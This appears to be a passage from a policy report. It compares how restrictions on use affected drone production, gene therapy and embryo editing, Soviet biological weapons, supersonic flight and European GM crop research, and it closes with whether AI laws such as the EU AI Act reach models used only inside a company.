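Ukraine shows how fast production can grow when an army will use almost any drone that works. Officials say the country had seven drone manufacturers before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 and about 500 by 2025. They say it made roughly 2.2 million drones in 2024 and aimed to make more than 4 million in 2025. Most were small quadcopters that cost a few hundred dollars each, flown by pilots wearing video goggles. In 2023 the government removed import taxes on parts, simplified military acceptance tests and allowed manufacturers a profit of up to 25%.

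Much of the knowledge was already public, because hobbyists had developed racing drones and free flight software long before the war. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that grew out of the community around 3D Robotics, guided some of the drones that attacked Russian bomber bases in June 2025, according to the technology site 404 Media. 3D Robotics had lost the consumer market, but anyone could still use the software.

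The war drove this growth more than looser rules did. Ukraine was fighting for survival, its government and foreign donors paid for the drones, and soldiers reported faults within days. Russia expanded its own production at a similar pace. The capability that spread was largely the ability to assemble and adapt drones, since many of the motors, batteries and cameras came from China. Production figures would overstate the capability of a country that lost access to those parts.

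Ukraine also kept a near-total wartime halt on arms exports. By 2025 its factories could make more drones than the government could afford, and manufacturers were asking to sell abroad. President Zelensky announced controlled exports that September. Some companies had meanwhile begun to arrange production in Denmark and Britain. The export halt was probably not their only reason, since they could also find foreign money there and were safer from Russian missiles.

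## Where did gene therapy and embryo editing develop when clinical use was restricted?

Developers of gene therapy had no early market like the hobbyists who bought drones while manufacturers waited for permission to serve businesses. Doctors could give patients an unapproved gene therapy only in a trial that the FDA allowed. Universities and hospitals did much of the work while companies stayed away, and large drug companies later bought the most promising results. The United States kept public money out of embryo editing and left no legal way to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. But scientists had published the methods, and in 2018 a researcher in China used them to produce the first babies from edited embryos, although China's rules also forbade it.

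### Treating a patient and changing an embryo

Gene therapy adds or alters genetic material in a patient's own cells. Researchers usually put a working gene into a vector that carries it into the cells, often a virus disabled so that it can't reproduce. Since 2012 they have also had CRISPR, which uses a short strand of RNA to guide a cutting protein to a chosen stretch of DNA. The cell repairs the cut imperfectly, which can switch a gene off. If researchers supply a template, the cell sometimes copies it and corrects the gene. Patients don't pass these changes on to their children.

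An edit to a fertilised egg can reach every cell of the person who grows from it, including eggs or sperm, so that person's children may inherit it. If the edit happens after the egg has begun to divide, only some cells will carry it, so testing a few can't show whether the rest do. The person who bears the risk also can't consent. Most governments with rules on the subject treat gene therapy for patients as medicine and forbid pregnancies with edited embryos. But both uses rely on largely the same tools, so a ban on such pregnancies can't stop the basic technique from becoming widely available while hospitals use it on patients.

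### American trials before and after Jesse Gelsinger

Two federal agencies oversaw American gene therapy, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which is the main public funder of medical research, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in 1974 amid worries about genetic engineering. By 1982 laboratory work had proved generally safe. According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, a report called "Splicing Life" then suggested that the committee take on reviewing plans for putting DNA into people. Finch and Gostin (2026), in *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*, date its first such review to 1989. The NIH's rules were a condition of its funding, so they bound universities more tightly than private companies, while the FDA controlled human trials regardless of who funded them.

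In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California at Los Angeles tested gene therapy on patients in Israel and Italy after failing to get permission in the United States. The experiments did not help the patients, according to Thompson (2000) in *Human Gene Therapy*, an article for the FDA's magazine. *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* reports that Cline lost all federal research funding. The government could therefore use funding conditions to punish conduct abroad, at least when a scientist depended on federal money.

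The first credible gene therapy trial began at the NIH in September 1990, and researchers around the world started more than 400 trials in the next ten years, with little success. In December 1995 a panel led by Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky told the NIH that no trial had definitively shown a benefit to patients, and that every vector had major shortcomings. At the same meeting the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) approved a trial at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), although some members thought it dangerous to send the viral vector straight to the liver.

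Jesse Gelsinger, 18, joined that trial. He had a disorder that stops the liver from breaking down ammonia, but a strict diet and pills kept it under control. In September 1999 researchers injected him with an adenovirus, a disabled form of a common cold virus, carrying a working copy of the gene. He died four days later, apparently after a massive immune reaction to the virus. FDA inspectors found that his ammonia level on the day of the injection should have excluded him. The university had not promptly reported serious side effects in two earlier patients, and the consent discussion had left out the deaths of monkeys given a similar treatment.

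On 21 January 2000 the FDA (2000) halted all eight of the institute's studies, reasoning that poor oversight of one suggested poor oversight of the rest. It also suspended trials at a Boston hospital and two liver cancer studies by the drug company Schering-Plough that used a method similar to Penn's. Public review had depended on researchers reporting problems, and many had not done so. LeRoy Walters, a former RAC chairman, told Thompson that the NIH had received reports of only 35 to 37 of 970 serious adverse events in one common type of trial.

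The Daily Pennsylvanian's *IHGT seeks permission to restart 2 trials* (2001) reported that Penn would drop six of the eight halted studies, many of which the provost considered outdated. In France, doctors had restored the immune systems of most of the first babies they treated for a severe inherited deficiency, but the treatment later caused a leukaemia-like illness in two of the children. CBS News reported that after the second case the FDA temporarily stopped about 27 American trials that used similar viruses on blood stem cells.

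The RAC's role shrank as the field became more familiar. From 2016 it reviewed only plans with unusual risks or ethical problems, about 1% of the total. In 2019 the NIH ended case review and stopped registering new trials, leaving the FDA and local boards in charge. A successor panel discussed new biotechnologies but did not review individual trials. Its members learned in 2025 that the government was closing it.

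### Universities carried the work, and companies bought it

Gelsinger's death drove drug companies away from the field, according to BioPharma Dive, an industry news site. John Swartley, who joined Penn's technology transfer office in 2007, recalled that in industry "there was almost nothing happening." Yet trials continued. Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues (2017), in *Gene therapies development*, counted 117 new trials worldwide in 1999, 120 in 2008 and, after a dip from 2009 to 2012, 163 in 2015. They attribute the dips to reports of harm. The FDA's holds probably contributed, but the 1995 panel had given companies a good reason to leave before Gelsinger died.

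Penn's treatment of James Wilson, who ran its gene therapy institute, is unusually close to a pure restriction on use. In May 2000 the university barred him from studies in people but let him continue animal and laboratory work. Over the next few years his group found new forms of adeno-associated virus (AAV), a small virus that tends to provoke a milder immune reaction than adenovirus. One of them, AAV9, is used to deliver the gene in Zolgensma, a treatment for a fatal muscle-wasting disease in infants. The bar may have pushed effort towards finding a better virus for delivering genes, which was the problem that most needed solving, though other laboratories were also turning to AAV.

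Universities normally hand a discovery to a company long before anyone tests it in patients, but when no company would buy their gene therapies, some had to develop them much further themselves. Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio set up manufacturing to clinical standards, learned to write its own FDA applications and ran the first human trial of what became Zolgensma. It licensed the treatment to a small company, AveXis, which Novartis bought for $8.7 billion. Roche paid $4.8 billion for Spark Therapeutics, a Philadelphia company with a treatment for a rare form of blindness, and Pfizer bought a spin-out from the University of North Carolina.

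Counts of sponsors, the organisations responsible for trials, broadly support this account. Shaha, Lourenco and colleagues (2025), in *Adoptive T‐cell therapies in the clinic*, classified 2,570 trials that used T cells, a type of immune cell, most of them genetically altered. BioPharma Dive reports a count of gene therapy trials active in 2019, and Applied Clinical Trials' *The Risk-Reward Proposition for CGT Clinical Trials* reports a count that an industry group published in 2022.

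| Trials counted | University, hospital or government sponsor | Industry sponsor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-cell therapy, 1990–2000 | 97% | 3% | Shaha and colleagues |
| T-cell therapy, 2001–12 | 87.5% | About 13% | Shaha and colleagues |
| T-cell therapy, 2013–25 | About 66% | 34% | Shaha and colleagues |
| Gene therapy active in 2019 | 60% (206) | 40% (135) | BioPharma Dive |
| Gene therapy, 2022 report | 27% (84) | 73% (222) | Applied Clinical Trials |

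Three years of change probably doesn't explain the large difference between the last two rows. The industry group listed cell therapies separately, and much of the academic work may be in that category, where academic and government trials outnumbered industry trials 656 to 424. In the T-cell figures, industry's share grew, but the number of academic trials also rose, from about 35 in the 1990s to about 1,500 since 2013, as calculated from the percentages.

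Companies returned to gene therapy even though the basic requirement for FDA permission remained. Hanna and colleagues think the turning point may have been 2012, when Europe approved its first gene therapy, Glybera, for a rare disorder of fat metabolism. Better vectors and the first strong results in leukaemia patients came at about the same time. By January 2026 the FDA had approved 48 cell and gene therapies, according to RAPS's *Strategic regulatory intelligence for cell and gene therapies*. Citeline's *Q2 2026 Gene, Cell + RNA Therapy Landscape Report* (2026) counts 2,217 gene therapies in development, which makes it unlikely that a small group of companies holds most of the capability. Late-stage trials and sales are concentrated in fewer companies, as they are for other drugs.

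Companies have stopped selling some approved gene therapies because demand was weak at the price. Glybera's maker sought about €1.1 million per patient, the French health authority declined to recommend the treatment, and the company let its approval lapse in 2017. Pfizer stopped selling Beqvez, its treatment for haemophilia B, in 2025, less than a year after the FDA approved it. In both cases, patients couldn't get a working treatment that the maker could produce and regulators had approved.

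Academic teams still do some of the most advanced work. In 2025 doctors at Penn and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia treated a baby with an edit designed for his mutation, about six months after they began work on it. His disorder, like Gelsinger's, prevented his liver from clearing ammonia. No company could expect to earn much from a medicine for one patient, so a public or charitable laboratory was the most likely developer under almost any rules.

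### An early approval in China, and trials run by hospitals

China approved a gene therapy, Gendicine, in 2003, nine years before Europe approved one. Gendicine uses an adenovirus to carry a tumour-suppressing gene into head and neck cancers. An American company, Introgen, had developed a very similar product, but in 2008 the FDA refused to accept its application for review, and Introgen filed for bankruptcy protection within months. This is a rare case in which nearly the same treatment faced a strict rule and a looser one, and it reached the market only under the looser one. But China had relied largely on evidence that tumours shrank, not that patients lived longer, so it isn't clear that Americans missed an effective drug.

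The early approval did not give China a lead in research. Hanna and colleagues found that China hosted 2.4% of the world's gene therapy trials up to 2015, compared with 67% for the United States. The American figure is somewhat inflated because the database took its American entries from the RAC's public register, and few other countries had one as complete.

China's looser rules for early hospital studies seem to have mattered more, because they let a hospital's own ethics committee approve tests of altered cells in patients. In June 2016, the RAC publicly reviewed the first American plan to use CRISPR-edited cells. A hospital in Chengdu treated its first patient with such cells that October, while Penn did not treat one until 2019. *CRISPR CLIP*, a review of gene-editing trials, later counted 35 in the United States, 30 in China and 22 in Britain. For CAR-T therapy, which reprogrammes a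 patient's T cells to attack cancer, *CAR-T cell therapy clinical trials* reports that universities and non-profit bodies led nearly half the Chinese trials and about 40% of those elsewhere.

China's clinical advantage has only partly carried over to approved products. China approved its first gene therapy for haemophilia B in 2025 (ASGCT, 2025), about three years after the United States approved its first. As with China's other new drugs, looser rules are only one of several reasons for the advantage.

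### Three American policies on embryos

Since 1996, the US Congress has attached the Dickey–Wicker amendment to the yearly health budget, barring federal health money for research in which scientists create or destroy human embryos. The NIH confirmed in 2015 that it would not fund gene editing in embryos. The amendment restricts research only through federal funding, so it does not prohibit privately funded work.

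A separate clause, in the FDA's budget since December 2015, blocks clinical use by treating any application involving an embryo with a heritable change as never received. Congress wrote it this way because a trial can normally begin 30 days after the FDA receives an application unless the agency objects, so forbidding the FDA to respond would have let these trials go ahead. Under the clause, the FDA can't approve a trial or tell the applicant what evidence would be enough. The clause expires with each budget, and Congress has kept renewing it.

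No US federal law forbids privately funded research on edited embryos as long as nobody starts a pregnancy, although some states restrict embryo research. One might therefore expect the work to have moved from public laboratories to private clinics and companies. Something similar happened with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which American clinics developed largely on patients' fees while the federal government, from the late 1970s, funded almost no IVF research.

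The bar on federal funding changed who paid for embryo editing research more than where it was done. In 2017 a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported correcting a heart-disease mutation in embryos, using university and private funds. Researchers at Columbia University, also without federal money, found in 2020 that cutting an embryo's DNA often caused the embryo to lose all or part of a chromosome. Both groups published their results and worked at universities that received large federal grants for other research. The bar probably limited the number of such groups, but it did not push the leading ones into companies.

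In a related case, the restricted clinical step did move abroad while the laboratory work stayed in the United States, as with early drug trials. Some women carry faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy and have a little DNA of their own. A doctor can transfer the nucleus of such a woman's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, and a daughter born from that egg will pass on the donor's mitochondrial DNA. John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, prepared an embryo this way and transferred it to the mother in Mexico, and a boy was born in 2016. The following year the FDA told Zhang to stop marketing the technique and pointed out that Congress had barred the agency from considering a trial.

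### The start-ups of 2025 and 2026

Companies that openly aimed to edit embryos for use in pregnancies attracted wide attention only in 2025. Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) described Bootstrap Bio, a Californian company about 18 months old that hoped to prevent inherited disease or enhance desirable traits. Manhattan Genomics, in New York, recruited a well-known IVF doctor and two reproductive biologists from a primate research centre. Particle News' *Altman and Armstrong Back Embryo Editing Startup Preventive* reported that Preventive, in San Francisco, had raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

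Two of the three companies soon closed. Bootstrap Bio did so in late 2025, and Undark (2026) reports that Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026. The companies blamed money and internal conflict, according to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of heritable editing. *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, May 2026) described Preventive and a newer company, Origin Genomics, as pursuing the idea.

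These companies' capabilities are hard to judge. Palmgren (2025), in *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing*, noted that neither Manhattan Genomics nor Preventive had named the diseases it would target or the exact techniques it would use. Preventive says it is not preparing a pregnancy and will publish its results, which would add to public knowledge. If a company published nothing, outsiders could not tell whether it was withholding a capability or had none.

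The sums are tiny beside the $8.7 billion Novartis paid for AveXis. The FDA clause is an obvious reason, since investors can't expect American sales from a product the agency is barred from considering. But demand would be limited even without it. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have a clinic test their IVF embryos and transfer an unaffected one. Editing would mainly be useful to the few couples who can't produce an unaffected embryo, or to people who want to enhance a child. Enhancement would require many edits, whose effects nobody can yet predict well. The chromosome losses found at Columbia are another deterrent, although the start-ups hoped newer editing methods would avoid them.

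### Britain licenses the research and forbids the use

Britain separates research from use more clearly than the United States does. Under a 1990 law, a public regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, licenses each project that uses human embryos, and researchers must stop using an embryo within 14 days of fertilisation. Public money can pay for the work. The law also makes it a crime to place an embryo with altered DNA in a woman, except in mitochondrial treatment.

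In February 2016 the UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority allowed Kathy Niakan's team at the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit human embryos. The team used CRISPR to switch off a gene and showed in 2017 that embryos need it to develop normally. Publicly funded scientists had learned to edit embryos and published their findings despite the ban on using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. The ban had not led to a cluster of British embryo-editing companies.

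That suggests funding rules largely determine whether public laboratories take part, while the ban on use discourages companies from investing. The evidence is weak because it comes from only two countries and a handful of laboratories. Britain also regulates the research itself through licensing, and the paperwork may have led some scientists to choose other subjects.

Mitochondrial treatment is a better example of what a legal route can do. Parliament authorised it in 2015 after years of public consultation, and the fertility regulator then considered patients one at a time. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births. Britain reported its first results nine years after Zhang, but its doctors worked in a public health service and planned to follow the children's health. The capability was still concentrated, because only one clinic held a licence.

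### He Jiankui and a rule that did not hold

In 2015, Chinese scientists in Guangzhou published the first attempt to edit human embryos, for which they chose embryos that could not develop into babies. Their paper described the method and reported that the edits often missed their target or reached only some cells. The team concluded that the method was far from ready for clinical use.

Despite restrictions on clinical use, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and used CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child in 2019. The children had little to gain, because clinics could already prevent infection from the father by washing the sperm before IVF. The edits did not match the natural variant known to protect against HIV, and at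 least one twin appeared to have a mixture of edited and unedited cells.

China's health ministry had barred fertility clinics since 2003 from altering the genes of embryos for reproduction. A court later found that the team that edited the embryos had forged ethics approvals and deceived the doctors who performed the procedures. Several American scientists had known of the plan beforehand, but none made it public. The project needed only a small team, published techniques, an IVF clinic and people willing to break the rules, not a large company or state programme.

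The authorities charged He Jiankui with illegal medical practices, and he served a three-year prison sentence, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*. The charge was an awkward fit because it was meant for people who treat patients without a licence. In 2021 China amended its criminal code to specifically prohibit implanting an edited or cloned embryo, with up to seven years in prison in serious cases.

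The births are strong evidence that a ban on use can fail once the methods are public. They are weaker evidence about bans with serious penalties, because the 2003 standards carried no specific criminal punishment. Reports on the start-ups in 2025 and 2026 describe plans and laboratory work but no pregnancies, as one would expect if tougher laws and He Jiankui's disgrace were deterring people. But the technical problems would also deter careful scientists, and a clinic that succeeded in breaking the law would have good reason to hide it. Chinese scientists may still edit embryos in the laboratory for up to 14 days, so China now combines legal research with a criminal ban on use, much like Britain.

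## Do biological weapons, supersonic flight and modified crops show the same pattern?

The Soviet Union used tens of thousands of staff to break the treaty on biological weapons, whereas He Jiankui had a small team, and capability built up in Soviet state laboratories. Supersonic passenger flight lapsed after the United States banned it over land. Field research on genetically modified (GM) crops mostly left the European Union (EU) after governments there stopped approving new ones. In each case, something other than the rule could explain much of what happened.

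### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited biological warfare but left governments free to develop and stockpile the weapons. Several governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind, which gave them a reason to keep biological weapons ready. The Soviet programme began in the 1920s, and Britain and the United States started theirs during the Second World War.

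The Biological Weapons Convention went further. It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. Article I, in the text published by the non-profit NTI, forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It does not mention research, and it permits protective work such as making vaccines. Whether a laboratory is obeying the treaty can therefore depend on why it is studying a germ, which outsiders can't easily tell. The treaty has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

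The Soviet Union was beginning a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme just as it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, describes as an ostensibly civilian body that managed a top-secret weapons programme. Its institutes also worked on ordinary medicines, which made the cover more believable. The military and civilian parts employed as many as 65,000 people between 1928 and 1992, according to a review on the bookseller Abbey's page for *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The Federation of American Scientists says only 1,000 to 2,000 of Biopreparat's scientists were experts on deadly pathogens.

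Little of this depended on the treaty's omission of research. Soviet scientists could legally study diseases and keep small stocks of germs for testing vaccines. But the state also developed and produced weapons, which Article I expressly forbids. The expansion began before the treaty took effect in March 1975, so the earliest work may not have breached it, but the weapons work after that date was a plain violation. The freedom to do research and protective work mattered mainly because it gave officials an innocent explanation for the institutes.

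Outsiders took a long time to learn how big the programme was. In 1979 an accident at a military site in Sverdlovsk released anthrax and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not go and check. Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. A more senior manager, Kanatjan Alibekov, defected in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. More than half of Biopreparat's scientists eventually left, many for Western laboratories.

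The strongest rival explanation for the Soviet expansion is fear of the United States, which had ended its own offensive programme in 1969. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that, according to Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's history of the Soviet programme, American intelligence had spread false stories that the US programme was continuing in secret. Soviet officials appear to have believed these stories and increased production of at least one weapon as a result. Official Soviet statements are poor evidence of what the leaders believed, because the Soviet Union had been inventing accusations of American germ warfare since 1949, according to Leitenberg's testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). If fear drove the expansion, it would probably have happened without any treaty.

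The case supports one prediction of the model of a developer's decision, that an owner will build a capability it values enough for its own use, even with no prospect of sales. It also exposes the model's assumption that everyone pays A, the cost of meeting the rule. A government that expects no inspection can ignore the rule and face consequences only if somebody finds out. The model doesn't explain why the United States gave up its weapons three years before the treaty. American officials thought their nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary, so the private value may have been low. The Soviet lead therefore grew partly because other countries had stopped.

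### Did the ban ground supersonic airliners?

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that people below hear as a boom. In 1964 the US government flew military jets over Oklahoma City for six months to find out how much of this noise the public would accept, and about a quarter of the residents it surveyed said they could not learn to live with it. The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 to protect the public from the booms, according to *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

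Companies could still design supersonic aircraft, test models in wind tunnels and fly over the sea. The ban covered only civil aircraft, according to the House Republican Policy Committee, so military supersonic flights could continue. But companies needed specific permission to test supersonic aircraft over land, according to AVweb's *FAA To Propose New Rules For Supersonic Aircraft*, so the rule on flying also restricted some research, as with drones.

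The White House's *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight*, an executive order of June 2025, blames regulation for stopping supersonic flight over land for more than 50 years. The dates don't fit this explanation well. Congress cut off funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde, the British-French airliner, in January 1973, about two months before the FAA issued the ban. The airlines could anticipate the ban because the FAA had proposed it in 1970, but they also had good reason to worry about costs. Concorde burned roughly as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a Boeing 747, which carried about four times as many passengers. The price of oil then quadrupled in 1973–74.

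Two comparisons suggest that costs and low demand would have stopped large supersonic airliners even without the ban. The ban never applied over the ocean, and Concorde flew between Europe and New York until 2003. But only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with the national airlines of the two countries that had paid for the plane's development, and nobody built a successor for the same legal routes. The Soviet Union let its Tupolev Tu-144 fly passengers at supersonic speed over land, between Moscow and Alma-Ata, but the service lasted only about seven months and 55 passenger flights. The Soviet case is weaker evidence because the Tu-144 was unreliable and Soviet planners did not depend on ticket sales.

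The ban still reduced the possible market. A manufacturer must recover enormous development costs from the aircraft it sells, and the ban ruled out routes such as New York to Los Angeles. It may have mattered most for business jets, whose owners pay heavily to save time and often fly over land. Aerion, an American company that designed one, closed in 2021 because it could not raise enough money, though the ban was only one of the risks its investors faced. Raptor Group's *FAA proposes ending USA's 53-year ban on civilian overland supersonic flight*, published on an investor's website, acknowledges that the technical difficulty and the cost of certification remain formidable.

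The 1973 rule also gave companies little reason to make quieter aircraft. It limited speed, so a company that eliminated the sonic boom would still have needed special permission to exceed the limit. In the model, A stayed prohibitively high whatever the developer did. A noise limit would make A depend partly on research, because a quieter design could meet the limit.

The FAA now proposes to make that change. The 2025 order gave it until 3 December 2025 to repeal the ban, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The agency missed that deadline and published only a proposal, *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), on 2 July 2026. It would replace the ban with a standard based on how much of the boom reaches the ground. The public had until 17 August to comment, and the ban stays in force until the FAA issues a final rule.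 In *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Coming to US*, the FAA also promised a second rule later in the year.

Several test aircraft flew or won permission to fly while the ban was in force:

| Aircraft | Developer | Test or permission |
|---|---|---|
| XB-1 | Boom Supersonic, a private company | Flew faster than sound in January 2025 |
| X-59 | NASA | In flight tests in California in March 2026 |
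| Mk 2.1 | Hermeus, a private company | FAA permission from April 2026 for supersonic tests over a missile range in New Mexico |

The date for the XB-1 comes from AIAA's *Trump Orders FAA to Repeal Ban on Overland Supersonic Flight* (2025), and the details for the Mk 2.1 come from PolicyRisk, a site that summarises regulations. Boom wants to keep the sonic boom from reaching the ground by flying at the right height and only slightly faster than sound. This is possible because sound travels faster in warm air near the ground than in the cold air above, which bends shock waves upwards. The X-59 relies on its shape instead, and AIN's *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (2026) describes the aircraft as designed to soften the boom to a "thump".

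The lapse of supersonic airliners fits the model's prediction that nobody builds a heavily restricted product with no private use. But for large airliners, the better explanation seems to be that they would have lost money even without the ban. Air forces were exempt and kept flying faster than sound, but this didn't preserve the ability to carry 100 passengers cheaply or quietly at those speeds, because they had little need for it. If the FAA lifts the ban and airlines still buy few supersonic aircraft, the case against the ban will look weaker.

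### Europe stops approving modified crops

EU law required permission to grow a GM plant outdoors as well as to sell it, so field research was regulated too. But only approvals for sale stopped in October 1998, and in June 1999 ministers from five countries agreed to hold up new ones until the EU had revised its law. Companies could still apply to national authorities for field trials, so the number of trials can be used to test a central assumption of the model, that a barrier to selling a product discourages the research that comes before it.

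*A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) found that notices of new field trials in Europe fell by 76% between 1998 and 2001, to 61. Meanwhile, the United States was receiving between 900 and 1,100 notices a year, according to *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, a journal article reproduced by the campaign group GMWatch. The totals aren't directly comparable, because American developers had to file every year and the average European notice covered 2.6 years. Still, the American figures make it unlikely that European companies stopped because the technology had no promising uses left.

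European researchers also surveyed companies and institutes about their GM projects. Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* reports that 39% had cancelled projects in the previous four years. About two-thirds of large companies had cancelled at least one, though a company with many projects is more likely to have dropped one. The top three reasons for cancelling were the unclear legal situation, low public acceptance and an uncertain market.

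Public rejection is the strongest rival explanation, and opinion surveys can roughly test it. The table's trial figures to 2002 come from Germany's public health institute, as copied by GMWatch (2002). The survey results and later trial figures come from Ichim (2020), *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*. The 2010 trial figure is calculated from the 89% fall that Ichim reports over the following years.

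| Year | EU field-trial applications | Europeans who supported GM food |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 245 | 50% |
| 1999 | 248 | 39% |
| 2002 | 49 by mid-November | 42% |
| 2010 | About 90 | 26% |
| 2014–18 | About 10 a year | – |

Support fell between 1996 and 1999 while the number of trials held steady. Trials then collapsed while support rose slightly, and by 2010 trials had partly recovered although support was at its lowest. This timing fits the block on approvals, which ended in 2004, better than public opinion. But the block and public opinion are hard to separate, since ministers acted partly because voters objected. Supermarkets also began removing GM ingredients around 1999, which reduced expected sales regardless of the law.

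The recovery was smaller than researchers had hoped. In 2003 they expected a surge in trials under new EU laws, according to CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*. Instead there were 868 notices from 2002 to 2018, about half as many as in the previous decade. By 2018 the EU had approved only three GM plants for cultivation. Activists had also destroyed trial plots, which discouraged research separately from the sales rules and shoppers' preferences.

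Ichim argues that Europeans have since become more relaxed, citing a fall in the share worried about GM ingredients from 66% in 2010 to 27% in 2019. The real change is probably smaller, because people rated each food risk separately in 2010 but picked the ones that concerned them most from a list in 2019.

### BASF leaves for North Carolina

The German chemical company BASF announced in January 2012 that it would move the headquarters of its plant science division from Limburgerhof to Raleigh, North Carolina. DW's *Giving in?* (2012) reports that two smaller sites, in Germany and Sweden, would close. A Slashdot post by ananyo, *BASF Moves GM Plant Research From Europe To US*, reports that the division had 220 staff in Europe and that 123 jobs would move to North Carolina. BASF stopped developing crops meant only for European farmers, but research would continue at sites including Ghent and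 Berlin, according to Potato Business' *BASF to concentrate plant biotechnology activities on main markets in America*.

BASF kept the capability after the move. A year later it began a project on fungus-resistant maize in North Carolina, with test fields there and in the Midwest (BASF, 2013). The division still spent about €150 million on research in 2015, according to BASF.

BASF said it was moving because of a lack of acceptance among "the majority of consumers, farmers and politicians", a reason that covers both regulation and the main rival explanation, weak demand. Its experience with one product suggests that approval alone would not have kept it in Europe. In 2010, 14 years after the application, the EU let farmers grow BASF's Amflora, a potato with altered starch for industrial use. Few farmers planted it, and BASF abandoned it when it announced the move. The delay and the lack of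 customers were both costly.

French researchers and companies also took field trials to Britain and Argentina, according to *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops* (Ricroch, Desachy and colleagues, 2024). No French law prohibits such trials, but the last one in France was in 2013. Ricroch and colleagues attribute the earlier departure of large German firms' research centres to rejection of GM products on the EU market.

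The crop case supports the model's prediction that a barrier to sale reduces research, and reduces it more at home than worldwide. Companies also had a commercial reason to move research abroad, because Europe restricted growing GM crops much more than importing them. By 2018 it had granted 99 approvals for GM food and 100 for animal feed, so a company could develop a crop in America and sell the seed to farmers there, and the harvest could still be shipped to Europe.

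The evidence on concentration is thinner. Large companies filed 65% of European trial notices from 1991 to 2001 and small ones 6%, but those shares cover the whole decade, so they can't show whether the block changed them. Lheureux and Menrad expected small firms to stay out even if the law improved, because they had already cut back their research.

### The new EU law on gene editing

The EU has now loosened its rules for some newer crops. In 2018 its highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the GM law, even if they contained no DNA from another species. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides them into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, with limits on the number and size of the changes. Once an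 authority confirms that a plant qualifies, the GM rules no longer apply to it in field trials or on the market. Category 2 covers the rest, which stay under the GM rules. Category 1 excludes plants edited to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide, as well as plants with genes from species they could not breed with.

The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but the European Commission says it will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then developers need the same permissions as before.

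Some European laboratories kept the relevant skills. Ricroch and colleagues counted 187 field trials of modified crops worldwide in 2022 and 2023. Europe, including Britain, had 31 of these, 13 of which involved gene editing. All the gene-edited plants on trial in the EU would have fallen into the lighter category under the Commission's 2023 proposal. The researchers suggest that laboratories may have been avoiding plants they expected to be hard to sell. In the model, developers respond this way to a rule they see coming. But the Commission published its proposal only in July 2023, after many of these trials had begun, so the researchers' other explanation, that older methods remain better for large changes to a plant's DNA, seems at least as likely.

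## Do current AI laws reach models used only inside the company?

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States don't require a company to get permission to run its own model internally. By contrast, European companies needed permission to grow a genetically modified plant outdoors, even for research. California requires large developers to report on the risks of internal use, and New York has passed a similar law, but officials get only summaries that they can't easily check. In the EU, it is disputed whether the AI Act covers a model that never leaves the company.

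### When the EU AI Act applies

The Act treats models and systems differently. A model is the trained program itself, and a system, such as a coding assistant that can open files and run programs, combines a model with other software. The most relevant duties concern general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The company behind such a model must assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

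Two events can bring a product under the Act. The European Union's *Article 2 Scope* (2024) defines "placing on the market" as first making a system or model available on the EU market, and "putting into service" as supplying a system for first use, either to someone else or "for own use in the Union". Own use seems to include internal use, but Article 2 applies "putting into service" only to systems. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market.

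Article 2 also contains two research exemptions. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Like the exemption for laboratory tests of a drug, it ends when use begins. Article 2(6) still applies during use, but only to systems and models that a company builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".

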